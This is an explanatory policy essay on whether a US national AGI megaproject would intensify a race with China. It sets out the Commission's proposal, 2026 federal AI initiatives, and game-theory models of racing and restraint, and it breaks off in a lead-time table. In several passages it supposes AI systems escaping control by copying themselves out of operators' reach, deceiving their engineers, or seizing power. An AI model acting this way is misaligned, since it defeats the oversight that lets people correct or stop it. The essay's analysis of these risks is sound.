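# Arguments that a national AGI megaproject would intensify racing and raise risk

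## What a national AGI megaproject is, and where the United States and China stand

A national AGI megaproject is a large program, funded and directed by a state, whose stated aim is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence (ASI) before anyone else. AGI is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. A single AGI system could keep a company's books, draft its contracts and fix its software about as well as its accountants, lawyers and engineers. ASI is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It might, for example, find in a month a cure that would have taken the world's medical researchers thirty years.

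Some American politicians, advisers and AI researchers want the United States to start a national AGI megaproject, mostly arguing that China will otherwise build AGI first. Their critics think it would speed up an already dangerous race. As of December 2026 the United States has no such project, although the names and slogans of several federal initiatives suggest one.

The closest familiar example of a national megaproject is the Apollo program, for which the US government chose a goal, set a date and paid contractors to meet it. Unlike a moon landing, AGI has no definition that researchers agree on, so a government could find it hard to say when its project had finished.

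### What the Commission proposed

The main official proposal for such a project is in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). Congress created the Commission, which can only advise, in 2000 to report on how trade with China affects national security. All twelve members approved the report, and the first of their 32 recommendations was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

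The Commission defines AGI more broadly than usual. Its definition covers systems that match or beat humans in every cognitive domain, and adds that they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task," which describes superintelligence. A program that aimed past every human expert would alarm a rival much more than one that stopped at the level of a skilled professional.

The commissioners proposed that Congress give the executive branch multiyear contracting authority, and the money to use it, to pay leading AI, cloud and data center companies. The companies would stay in business as contractors, and the government would not need to build its own laboratory. The commissioners also proposed that the secretary of defense give a "DX Rating" to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem."

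Under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which rests on the Defense Production Act of 1950, the US government can rate its orders DO or DX. DO orders take priority over ordinary commercial orders, and DX orders take priority over both. A company must normally accept a rated order, and must delay other work if it cannot otherwise deliver on time. It then passes the rating on to its own suppliers. The Pentagon reserves DX for a small number of urgent programs. In 2007 it gave the rating to the mine-resistant trucks that troops needed in Iraq.

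Suppose a chip maker has one batch of processors and three customers: a cloud company, the Air Force with a DO order, and an AGI project with a DX order. The project gets its processors first and the cloud company waits longest. The DX rating doesn't increase the supply of processors, so an AI company that stayed outside the project could get its hardware late, which gives it some reason to join.

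The recommendation contains no budget, deadline, safety requirement or estimate of how close China is to AGI. On the day the report came out, the journalist who writes The Obsolete Newsletter accused the Commission of calling for a militarized race on "threadbare evidence," and the complaint is fair against the recommendation as worded. But the proposal suited the politics of the time. Axios (2025), which interviewed two of the commissioners the following February, described a bipartisan desire to outcompete China and little intention in Congress or the administration to regulate AI.

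The commissioners chose the Manhattan Project as their model. The US Army set it up in the summer of 1942 and tested an atomic bomb in July 1945. It cost roughly $2 billion at the time, or tens of billions in today's dollars. Most of its workers did not know what they were making, and Harry Truman learned the full story only after he became president.

### Terms in the dispute

The Washington Times (2024), reporting the Commission's proposal, called the Manhattan Project a "crash project." A crash program is a state effort that spends heavily and accepts unusual risk to meet an early deadline. In the Manhattan Project, the Army built full-scale plants for several ways of making bomb material at once because nobody knew which would work in time. Other megaprojects are slow, such as ITER, the international fusion reactor in France, which has been in development for decades. Much of the critics'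 case is about crash programs and is weaker against a project with no deadline.

A race is a contest in which each side speeds up because it fears the other will reach the goal first. For example, a lab might cut its safety testing from eight weeks to four because it expects a rival to release a model in five. The rival might then hear of this and cut its own testing, even though neither lab has learned anything new about whether its model is safe. Ordinary competition for customers can produce the same hurry, but states in a race fear defeat or domination, and a government will give up far more to avoid those than a company will to protect its market share.

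Fear of this kind can grow even between states that have no wish to attack each other. In what is called the security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make another less safe and lead it to respond. For example, when a country builds missile defenses to protect its cities, its neighbor's missiles deter less. The neighbor builds more of them, and the first country ends up facing a larger arsenal than before. AI is prone to this problem because the same model can find flaws in a network for its owner to repair or for an enemy to exploit.

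The stakes look highest to people who expect AI to give a state a decisive military advantage, a lead so large that the state could defeat or disarm any rival, including nuclear powers. A state would have this advantage if it could find every enemy missile submarine and block every launch order at the same moment. Better drones or hacking tools would fall well short of that, because a nuclear power that lost a battle to them could still retaliate with nuclear weapons.

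Loss of control is a different danger, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions, for example because it has copied itself to computers its operators cannot reach. A general who orders an AI-guided strike and gets exactly that strike has control, however bad the order was. A project could win its race and still end in disaster for the winner if people lost control of the AI it built.

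### What exists in December 2026

The federal program that most resembles a megaproject is the Department of Energy's Genesis Mission. The executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Trump, 2025), issued on November 24, 2025, called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project." The order sets up a program to use AI in science. It directs the department to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and the government's scientific data into one platform, train large models for particular sciences on it, and have AI agents test hypotheses and automate parts of research.

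The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges in fields such as fusion, critical materials and biotechnology. It had 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them, if funding allowed. The aim is to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*), and the order does not mention artificial general intelligence.

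The funding also looks more like a research program than a crash effort. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) gives a first-year total of 297 projects. Graham (2026), in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, reported $159 million for the newest group of larger awards. This round is only part of the budget, but it is divided among a dozen teams, while the Manhattan Project concentrated on one weapon.

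Still, the comparison with the Manhattan Project has some basis. Trump's order opens by saying the country is in a race for "global technology dominance" in AI, and it requires computing that can support large-scale model training. A president who wanted an AGI project could start from that platform, though nobody has yet ordered the department to start one.

The official vocabulary has since become confusing. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed a second order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which directs executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI." The change covers websites, letters, reports and policy documents, but not statutes. The order gives the new term the meaning that federal law already gave to artificial intelligence, as *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal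 agencies* (Giella, 2026) explains. That meaning includes any machine-based system, such as a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that humans set.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition. About a week after that deadline, Giella was still citing the order's own wording. Compliance has been patchy. Giella found both the old and new terms on several departments' pages, and California's governor has told state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence".

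The technology industry normally writes "superintelligence" as one lowercase word, while the government writes "Super Intelligence," and the spelling is often a reader's only clue to which meaning is intended. The government's site, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, includes the line "America is in a race for Super Intelligence." Under the order's definition, that is a claim about AI in general, which officials had been making for years. In the industry's sense, it would mean a national effort to build machines that outthink everyone. Nothing listed on the site supports the industry's sense. Its flagship is the Genesis Mission, labeled an "SI-for-Science initiative," and much of the rest concerns schools, data center permits and exports.

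On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force." According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), it is a task force that will coordinate federal work on AI and consult companies, consumers, religious organizations and others. Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other members are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. The group reports to the president and his chief of staff. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted that Trump had not said what powers it would have. Having an intelligence chief lead the Force is relevant to the critics' worry about secrecy, but the announcement did not give it a laboratory or instruct it to build a model.

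Private companies still develop frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time. *Memorandum for President Trump on the Defense Transition*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, described this development as exclusively private. The administration's conduct in 2026 fits that description, because it asked developers for early access to their models, which it would not need to do if it directed the development itself. In June, Trump signed an order that encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access to advanced models before release; earlier drafts had asked for 90, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

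The rest of the year's policy shows the same preference for partnership. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, reported that a presidential memorandum in June called for closer work between national security agencies and AI companies, and told the agencies to help guard frontier models and data centers against foreign adversaries. In September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with the companies over regulating them.

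The US government's AI program does not aim to build AGI, and the government does not direct the companies at the frontier. A megaproject would combine the program and the companies in a state-directed effort to build AGI. The United States is nearer to such a project than it was in 2024, because the government now has a shared computing platform, a coordinating body and closer ties to the companies, some of which also hold military contracts. But neither Congress nor the president has decided to start one.

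### The American lead over China

How much a project could gain depends partly on how far ahead the United States already is. Trump assumes the country is ahead. In the announcement Fortune reported, he tasked the Super Intelligence Force with ensuring that America "continues to lead the World."

If that lead is narrow, an advocate can argue that it is fragile and needs state support. A critic can argue that China is close enough to respond to any American push and has good reason to try. The size of the lead alone cannot settle the disagreement, because each argument depends on a forecast of what China would do next. The two governments are at least talking for now. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) dates their agreement on a formal AI dialogue to September 26, three days before the renaming order.

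The critics' case against a national project consists of five claims:

1. By declaring a project to reach AGI first, the United States would signal to other states that it seeks dominance over them.
2. China would respond with a larger and more concentrated effort of its own, and the American lead would shrink or become more dangerous to hold.
3. Political deadlines would produce haste, and the people running the project would cut safety work to meet them.
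4. Defense money and defense leadership would militarize the technology, pulling it toward weapons and away from civilian uses.
5. Secrecy would move the important decisions behind classification, where outside scientists, the public and foreign governments could not check them.

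## The argument that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose

The critics' central argument appeared in December 2024, a month after the Commission's recommendation. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence would endanger every state in it, including the winner, and that the usual reasons for racing are also what would make the race so dangerous.

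They call this an internal critique. They start from the assumptions of people who want to race, without defending those assumptions, and work out what else would follow. The argument has force only for someone who accepts those assumptions. An economist who expects AI to spread slowly through offices and factories, as electricity did, can ignore it, but also has little reason to want a crash program.

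### The two premises

The first premise is that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage to the first state that built it. Katzke and Futerman quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who expects those who have it to hold "complete dominance over those who don't." For that to happen, the leap in capability would have to be sudden, because gradual progress would let rivals build their own systems and stay roughly level, or see what was coming and interfere in time. The system would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence.

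The argument is about superintelligence rather than AGI because a country might gain more from AGI by spreading it through its economy than by building it first, in which case building it first would not decide the race. The Commission's proposal names AGI but defines it as surpassing every human expert, so the argument applies to the proposal.

The second premise is that governments understand what superintelligence could do and act rationally to survive. Defensive realism is the view in international relations that states mainly seek security rather than conquest. A government that had never heard of superintelligence, or did not care about its own survival, would have no motive to race.

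Katzke and Futerman treat both premises as certain, but governments are not certain of either. A president who saw a one in five chance of a decisive advantage might fund a project as insurance, while a rival with the same estimate might decide that the chance was too small to risk a war over. The argument therefore works better against advocates who are confident in the premises than against those who are unsure.

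### War, loss of control and power at home

If China's leaders accept the two premises, they would see a nearly finished American project as the end of their nuclear deterrent. They might strike data centers or chip plants with cyberattacks or conventional missiles, betting that the United States would not answer a limited attack with nuclear weapons.

Better security would not remove the danger of an American project. If foreign spies can get in, as Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, rivals will keep pace and the United States will have paid for part of their research. Keeping spies out would take away rivals' easiest way of keeping up and give them more reason to attack. Strict security would probably also concentrate the work at fewer sites, making it easier to attack.

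Katzke and Futerman see only three conditions under which the risk of war would be low:

- Rivals have not grasped what superintelligence could do. But then they are not racing, and the United States has nobody to beat.
- The United States hides how far it has got. This would be hard, because the project would need enormous amounts of power and chips, and foreign agencies would notice where well-known researchers had gone.
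- China thinks it has a good enough chance of winning that an attack is not worth the risk. Then the race is very close, and the United States has no time to spare for safety.

The last condition is awkward for advocates, many of whom hope that a comfortable lead would let the United States slow down at the most dangerous stage. If the premises are right, such a lead would frighten China into attacking.

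But the list omits a rival that could understand the danger, know it was losing, and still hold back because the other side has nuclear weapons. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) take this possibility seriously in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, although they too oppose racing. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over seemingly harmless activity, and they expect many leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They think an attack becomes more likely if a rival's AI is visibly and rapidly improving itself.

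If superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, losing control of it would be as harmful as possible, because a system that could defeat every foreign military could also defeat the one that built it. Loss of control would also be more likely, because a decisive advantage requires a sudden jump past other AI systems as well as past armies. Methods that controlled the previous system might fail on the new one, and engineers would have very little time to invent others. A race would also push both sides to move people from work on control to work on capability.

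Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. They claim only that it is much more likely if the first premise is true than if it is false. That is reasonable, but the risk could still be low. It could rise tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, and some governments would still accept it.

The third danger in this argument is that power would become concentrated at home. Whoever controlled a system that could overpower China's armed forces could also overpower Congress, the courts and the US Army. This might be a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment, and the rest of the country would have to rely on their goodwill. A race would make this worse, because the project would move quickly, in secret and without public input. An American victory could end the liberal democracy that the project was supposed to protect.

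Katzke and Futerman's shorter version for general readers, *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (AI Frontiers, 2025), describes the dangers as three successive barriers, all of which a state must clear to win anything worth having. If a state had an independent 80% chance of clearing each barrier, it would have only about a 51% chance of clearing all three.

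### How much trust restraint requires

Two governments can accept every warning about superintelligence, know that a race would be terrible for both countries, and still be unable to stay out of one. If they are in a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the United States and China are in a trust dilemma. Both sides prefer mutual restraint, but each prefers to race if it expects the other to race. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, meaning that neither side gains by changing course alone.

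They illustrate this with a table of payoffs, and their layout needs some care. Each side gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, which here means racing. Where the row player cooperates and the column player defects, they print "2,0". By the usual convention the row player's payoff comes first, so the state that held back would get 2 and the racer would get 0. Restraint would then pay better whatever the rival did, and neither side would need to trust the other. If the column player's payoff comes first, the table matches the trust dilemma that they describe in words, so that is presumably what they meant. One state's payoffs are then:

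| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **This state holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **This state races** | 2 | 1 |

The numbers are only illustrative, but we can use them to calculate how much trust a state needs. Suppose it thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*. On average, restraint is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is better when 10*p* > 1 + *p*, or *p* > 1/9. A government that saw only a one in eight chance of its rival holding back should therefore still hold back itself.

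That threshold is low because racing alone is worth only 2. If racing alone were worth 8, racing would be worth 1 + 7*p* on average and the threshold would rise to 1/3. If it were worth 12, racing alone would beat mutual restraint, so each side would race whatever it expected the other to do, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

Katzke and Futerman write that the necessary trust falls as the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing widens. That is true only if the payoff for racing alone stays the same. The gap is 9 in all three versions above, but the necessary trust rises from 1/9 in the first to 1/3 in the second, and in the third no amount of trust is enough.

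A declared national project makes China more likely to race by lowering its estimate of the chance that the United States will hold back. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to China, racing alone 8, mutual racing 1, and restraint alone 0. If Chinese leaders see a 50% chance of American restraint, holding back has an expected value of 5 and racing 4.5, so China holds back. Then Congress funds a program "dedicated to racing," and the Chinese estimate falls to 25%. Holding back is now worth 2.5 and racing 2.75, so China races, even though neither the technology nor China's goals have changed. American officials see the Chinese buildup and conclude that they were right to start the project.

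The same fall from one in two to one in four would not change China's choice in the other two versions. If racing alone is worth 2, one in four is still well above the threshold of 1/9, so China keeps holding back. If it is worth 12, China was racing anyway. The claim that a project would provoke China therefore depends on China being willing to hold back but not very sure that the United States will do the same. Advocates who think China will race regardless are in effect assuming that racing alone is worth 12.

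### Whether a state would rather win alone

The obvious objection is that a government might prefer sole possession of superintelligence to a world in which nobody has it. Katzke and Futerman answer that both countries would prefer not to build it if doing so carries any non-negligible chance of war, loss of control or upheaval at home. That does not follow, because whether a small chance of disaster outweighs a large prize depends on the size of both.

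A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, has a simple model of that trade-off. In the model, a world where nobody builds superintelligence is worth 0, winning is worth *W*, and a catastrophe is worth −*D*. If the chance of catastrophe is *q*, building alone is worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*. This is negative when *q* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *D*), so above that threshold it is better to hold back if the rival does too.

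If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma when the risk of catastrophe reaches 10%. The threshold is 1% if catastrophe is 99 times as bad, and 50% if it is only as bad as winning is good. A government with the nine-to-one view would still be in a prisoner's dilemma at a 5% risk, which is hardly negligible. Katzke and Futerman's answer therefore depends on the size of the risk, which they decline to estimate for loss of control.

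That formula does not include how bad it would be to lose the race, so Americans' fear of a Chinese victory, however strong, cannot turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. It can still wreck an agreement, because it raises the amount of trust each side needs. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20%, winning is worth 1, catastrophe is worth −9, and the countries have equal chances of winning if both race. If losing is worth −1, a state should hold back when it thinks its rival is at least about 44% likely to do the same. If losing is worth −3, the threshold rises to about 62%.

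Defensive realism offers another answer to the objection. A state that wants only security gains little from dominance if nobody threatens it, so it has no reason to prefer winning alone. Katzke and Futerman think it is fair to assume this motive of advocates, who mostly say that the United States must race to stop somebody else from dominating it. But they also quote Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who hopes that democracies can turn AI into "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991," a lasting version of the period after the Soviet collapse when America had no equal. Trump's order on the Genesis Mission also mentions dominance. A government that wants dominance for its own sake might well value winning alone at more than 10.

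Leaders also have motives that states do not. One reader of *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* pointed out that superintelligence might save the people in charge from aging and death. The concentration of power that Katzke and Futerman fear would be a disaster for most citizens, but a leader who expected to hold that power could see it as a reason to build superintelligence.

### An example in which building is rational

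Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which a government that puts survival first would still build superintelligence, to show that a threat to all of humanity does not always deter such a government. In their example, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling it and a 10% chance of catastrophe. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers equally bad whether or not China controls the system. The United States therefore builds because it sees that as the lower risk.

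The example assumes that the chance of a Chinese system is 20% whatever the United States does. The figure stays the same whether the United States holds back silently or signs an agreement, and whether or not it has spent the previous five years in a declared race. But advocates and critics mainly disagree about whether American actions change China's odds. If an agreement cut the chance of a Chinese system to 5%, holding back would be safer than building. An American project might instead have already raised that chance from 20% to 40%, and the increase it caused would then be the best argument for finishing it.

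The example also leaves out war. Even if the United States kept control of its system, building it might provoke a ruinous Chinese attack. If the chance of an attack in that case is above about 11%, the total risk from building exceeds 20% and holding back is safer. China's odds are also easier to change when a president is asked to launch a national project, one of the first decisions in a race, than when a government is on the verge of superintelligence and making the last.

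### The RAND model

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the think tank RAND, presents a model that can produce either kind of game. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one of them will build AGI, and it gets a payoff *A* while the other gets *B*. At equal speeds each has a 50% chance of being first, but if only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*. If either country accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c* to reflect the added risk of catastrophe.

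If its rival keeps to the baseline, a country that accelerates raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. This gain is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), but accelerating also brings a loss of *c*. If the gain is greater than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is greater, they are in what the RAND paper calls a coordination game, which here has the same structure as a trust dilemma.

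If *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.2, the gain from accelerating is 24. Each country can expect 60 if both keep to the baseline. If *c* is 10, a country that accelerates alone can expect 74, so both accelerate and each ends up with 50. If *c* is 30, a country that accelerates alone can expect only 54, so each does better to stay at the baseline as long as the other does.

A country needs far more trust to hold back here than in Katzke and Futerman's table. Once a rival has accelerated, the country loses *c* whatever it does, so holding back makes it no safer and forgoes the gain of 24 from racing. It should keep to the baseline only if it thinks the chance of its rival doing the same is above 24/*c*, which is 80% when *c* is 30. The threshold would fall to 1/9 only if *c* were 216, nine times the gain from racing. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two accelerating countries might be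 more dangerous than one. In that case, holding back would still reduce the danger after a rival had accelerated, and a country would need less trust to do it.

They also assume that both governments see the same benefits and risks. Without that assumption, one unworried government is enough to start the race. If Washington puts *c* at 10 and Beijing puts it at 30, Washington accelerates whatever Beijing does, and Beijing, if it knows this, does better to accelerate too.

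The baseline in the RAND model is slower development, whereas Katzke and Futerman compare building superintelligence with not building it. RAND's comparison is closer to the choice Congress would face, between leaving AI to the companies and adding a national project to their efforts, provided that the project would speed up development.

In a second version of the model, AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does both countries earn ordinary returns from AI. Even where a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma, they may hold back if going slower earns them more in the meantime and AGI still seems distant. When they expect AGI soon, those returns matter less and racing becomes more tempting, so predictions that AGI is imminent could make restraint harder.

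A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. In its simplest game, the United States and China end up sabotaging each other, although cooperation would bring both countries the most growth. Repeating the game makes the rivalry worse in Root's model but can help in Abraham and colleagues' model, so the effect of repetition depends on how the modeler sets up the game. But in both papers, cooperation becomes more feasible when the shared dangers are large.

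### From a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start from the prisoner's dilemma that they attribute to advocates and change one payoff at a time. The table gives one country's payoffs at each stage:

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
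| A mutual race is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning is worth less | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation is worth more | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

People who make this argument place a lower value on a race between both sides because they see several separate routes to catastrophe. An AI system could seize power. Its owners could use it to dominate everyone else. A rival could start a war to prevent that domination. Rapid change could break institutions one after another. People could also hand over control to AI bit by bit because their competitors were doing so. Alignment research, which aims to make AI do what its designers or users intend, directly addresses only the first route. The rest need laws, agreements and time for society to adapt. A race would leave less time for both adaptation and alignment research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each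 generation of AI before the next one replaces it.

The game is still a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival holds back, a country gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so proving that a mutual race would be awful gives neither a reason to stay out of it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then question how much a country would gain by winning the race. To dominate a rival, it might need AI many generations better than the rival's, and the rival could prevent that by stealing or copying its models. If AI began to improve itself very quickly, the leader might pull far ahead, but it would also be more likely to lose control of its AI, and then no country would have the advantage. They therefore cut the payoff for racing while the rival holds back from 4 to 3, and conclude that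 racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But racing is still weakly dominant, because it is as good as restraint if the rival holds back and better if the rival races, so a cautious government would still race.

The game becomes a trust dilemma only when Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, arguing that countries could cooperate on safety and perhaps deter each other from racing. With those numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 1/3 likely to do so. They warn readers not to put much weight on the numbers beyond their order, but this change alters the order. Their conclusion therefore depends on how good an arrangement the United States and China could reach, and they do not estimate how likely the necessary cooperation is.

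They also take no position on whether a country should race if its rival is certain to race no matter what. They think racing might be wrong even then, partly because human extinction may be far worse than domination by a rival. But they think such certainty is unrealistic, because a country that races gives its rival a reason to race, so a prediction that the rival will race can be self-fulfilling. In July 2025 they did not believe that a race to AGI had begun. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading labs and countries, and many top models were open for anyone to download.

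Rendall joined Katzke and Futerman for the October 2026 paper. They still held that China did not appear to be racing to superintelligence, though American talk of a race could push it into one. They name three risks: a rival could overtake the United States, the race could start a war, or people could lose control of the AI. In their earlier paper, Katzke and Futerman say little about the first risk, but it is the simplest objection to starting a race, because a country that is ahead today might go on to lose.

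Rendall and colleagues also criticize Aschenbrenner's plan for winning safely. He proposed that the United States build up a healthy lead, use part of it to work on safety when the dangerous stage arrived, and negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. They reply that China would first have to let itself fall behind without attacking, and then either accept American terms or be defeated without inflicting losses that the United States could not bear. The US government would also have to want to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does.

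## The case for a national project as its advocates make it

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for a national project in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays he published in June 2024, five months before the Commission's recommendation. Like the critics, he thinks people could lose control of superintelligence, and that a close race between the United States and China would be the most dangerous way to build it. He therefore wants the United States to get so far ahead that the race is no longer close, and he doesn't trust private companies to maintain that lead.

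He first presents the project as a forecast, predicting in his essay *IV. The Project* that the government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because officials will not leave such a weapon to a startup once they understand what it is building. He compares this with the spring of 2020, when Congress went from near indifference about covid to spending more than 10% of GDP within weeks. His deadline has not yet passed. A forecast is not a reason to want a project, but he adds that if one is coming anyway, starting early would leave more time to organize it and protect its secrets.

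### What a lead would be worth

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligent systems to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers, and to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that rate, a one-year lead would equal more than ten years of ordinary progress. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show how much such a gap matters in war. The American-led coalition did not greatly outnumber Iraq's forces, but its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died.

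Aschenbrenner thinks the advantage would hold even against a country with nuclear weapons, which Iraq lacked. Better sensors could find its submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones could sabotage its warheads, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile it had. The political scientist James Fearon rejects this in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection. He argues that a defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or find other ways to deliver them, and that the attacker could never rehearse the strike under real conditions. If Fearon is right, a nuclear power could survive losing the race, which weakens both the case for a crash program and Katzke and Futerman's critique, which relies on the same premise.

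Aschenbrenner also doesn't think the American lead is secure. By 2024 China could make chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100, and he estimated that Huawei's chip gave a third to half as much computing per dollar as an equivalent Nvidia chip. China had also added about as much electricity capacity in ten years as the United States has in total. He concluded that China could build larger data centers than the Americans and steal the methods it lacked.

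### Why the government should run it

Spies could steal an AI company's training methods as well as its weights, the numbers that make up a finished model. Aschenbrenner thinks the methods could be worth as much as a computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger. In *Lock Down the Labs*, he writes that Google DeepMind, perhaps the most secure of the labs, rated itself at level 0 on a scale where only level 4 offered a chance against the most capable states. He also cites an unnamed security expert who thought that China could probably steal the weights of an AGI even after a private crash program to protect them, and that only something close to a government project would bring the chance below 10%. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a later study of how to set up and secure such a project, says China has "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier lab.

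His proposed protections include data centers that are disconnected from outside networks and guarded as heavily as a military base. Researchers would work in sealed rooms under constant monitoring, and the National Security Agency would repeatedly attack the system to find weaknesses. Companies have little reason to go this far on their own. If security slows one lab by 10%, its competitors may overtake it, but the country is better off with slightly slower research that stays secret than with faster research that China steals.

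This is a strong argument for government protection, but protection does not require the government to direct the work or aim at AGI. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 told agencies to help guard frontier models while leaving the companies in charge of them. Private efforts exist too. The SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry, aims to give American labs the option of the highest security level within three years, according to a co-leader's talk, *Security*.

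Aschenbrenner also argues that if superintelligence is a weapon, it would be better under elected officials, courts and military law than under a chief executive. He notes that the special governance arrangements of AI labs "collapsed the first time they were tested," apparently referring to OpenAI's board, which dismissed the company's chief executive in November 2023 and took him back within days. By contrast, he argues, the US military has always had the means to seize power and has not done so.

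That comparison conflicts with another part of his case. He names generals' refusal of illegal orders as one safeguard. But he also imagines a dictator using superintelligence to run robotic soldiers and police that obey perfectly, which would end the risk of a coup or revolt. An American president with the same robots would not need the generals' consent either.

In the project he expects, the companies might work for the Pentagon, as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or form a joint venture with the government, so nothing would have to be nationalized. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He suggests that the Senate confirm the project's senior officials, because Congress knew almost nothing about the Manhattan Project. He is confident that the government would do the job better than startups, though not that it would do it well.

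### The lead-time argument

Advocates answer the critics most directly with an argument about safety. Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead of China when its engineers find signs that their next system may deceive them. They can stop for six months to work on the problem and still be six months ahead. If they are only one month ahead, the same pause leaves them five months behind, and a government that equates second place with subjugation will tell them to carry on.

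Aschenbrenner contrasts a two-year lead with a two-month lead. He thinks a project might need to delay for six months during an intelligence explosion, when AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. It might also have to shift much of its computing power from making the systems more capable to making them safe. Competing labs could not easily do either, because any lab that paused would fall behind the others. A merged project could make the decision for all of them.

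The lead is also meant to persuade China to negotiate. Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty signed during a close race would collapse, because a country that secretly broke it could gain a decisive advantage within months. Nuclear arms control in the 1980s was more stable because each side kept thousands of warheads, so hiding a few hundred would have changed little. He would therefore wait until the United States was clearly going to win, then offer China noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits if it accepted safety rules and gave up building its own superintelligence. He expects the temptation to attack American data centers to be "tremendous" at first, and hopes the offer would prevent a last-minute strike.

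His precedent is the nuclear nonproliferation regime, in which countries agreed to forgo nuclear weapons and got help with civilian nuclear power. But the Soviet Union and China already had nuclear weapons when countries signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, and the treaty let them keep their weapons. The precedent shows that a leader can offer benefits in exchange for restraint from countries that are not close competitors, but he needs restraint from the one country that is a close competitor.

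### What the argument requires

The arithmetic above holds the lead fixed, but a project would change it. Suppose that without a project the United States is 24 months from superintelligence and China is 36. The table shows what becomes of the lead under different assumptions, in months:

| Case | US finishes after | China finishes after | US lead | Lead after a six-month US pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
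| No theft and no change of pace | 24 | 36 | 12 | 6 |
| China steals nine months' worth of work | 24 | 27 | 3 | −3 |
| US goes 50% faster, China 20% faster | 16 | 30 | 14 | 8 |
| Both go 50% faster | 16 | 24 | 8 | 2 |
| US goes 50% faster, China 100% faster | 16 | 18 | 2 | −4 |

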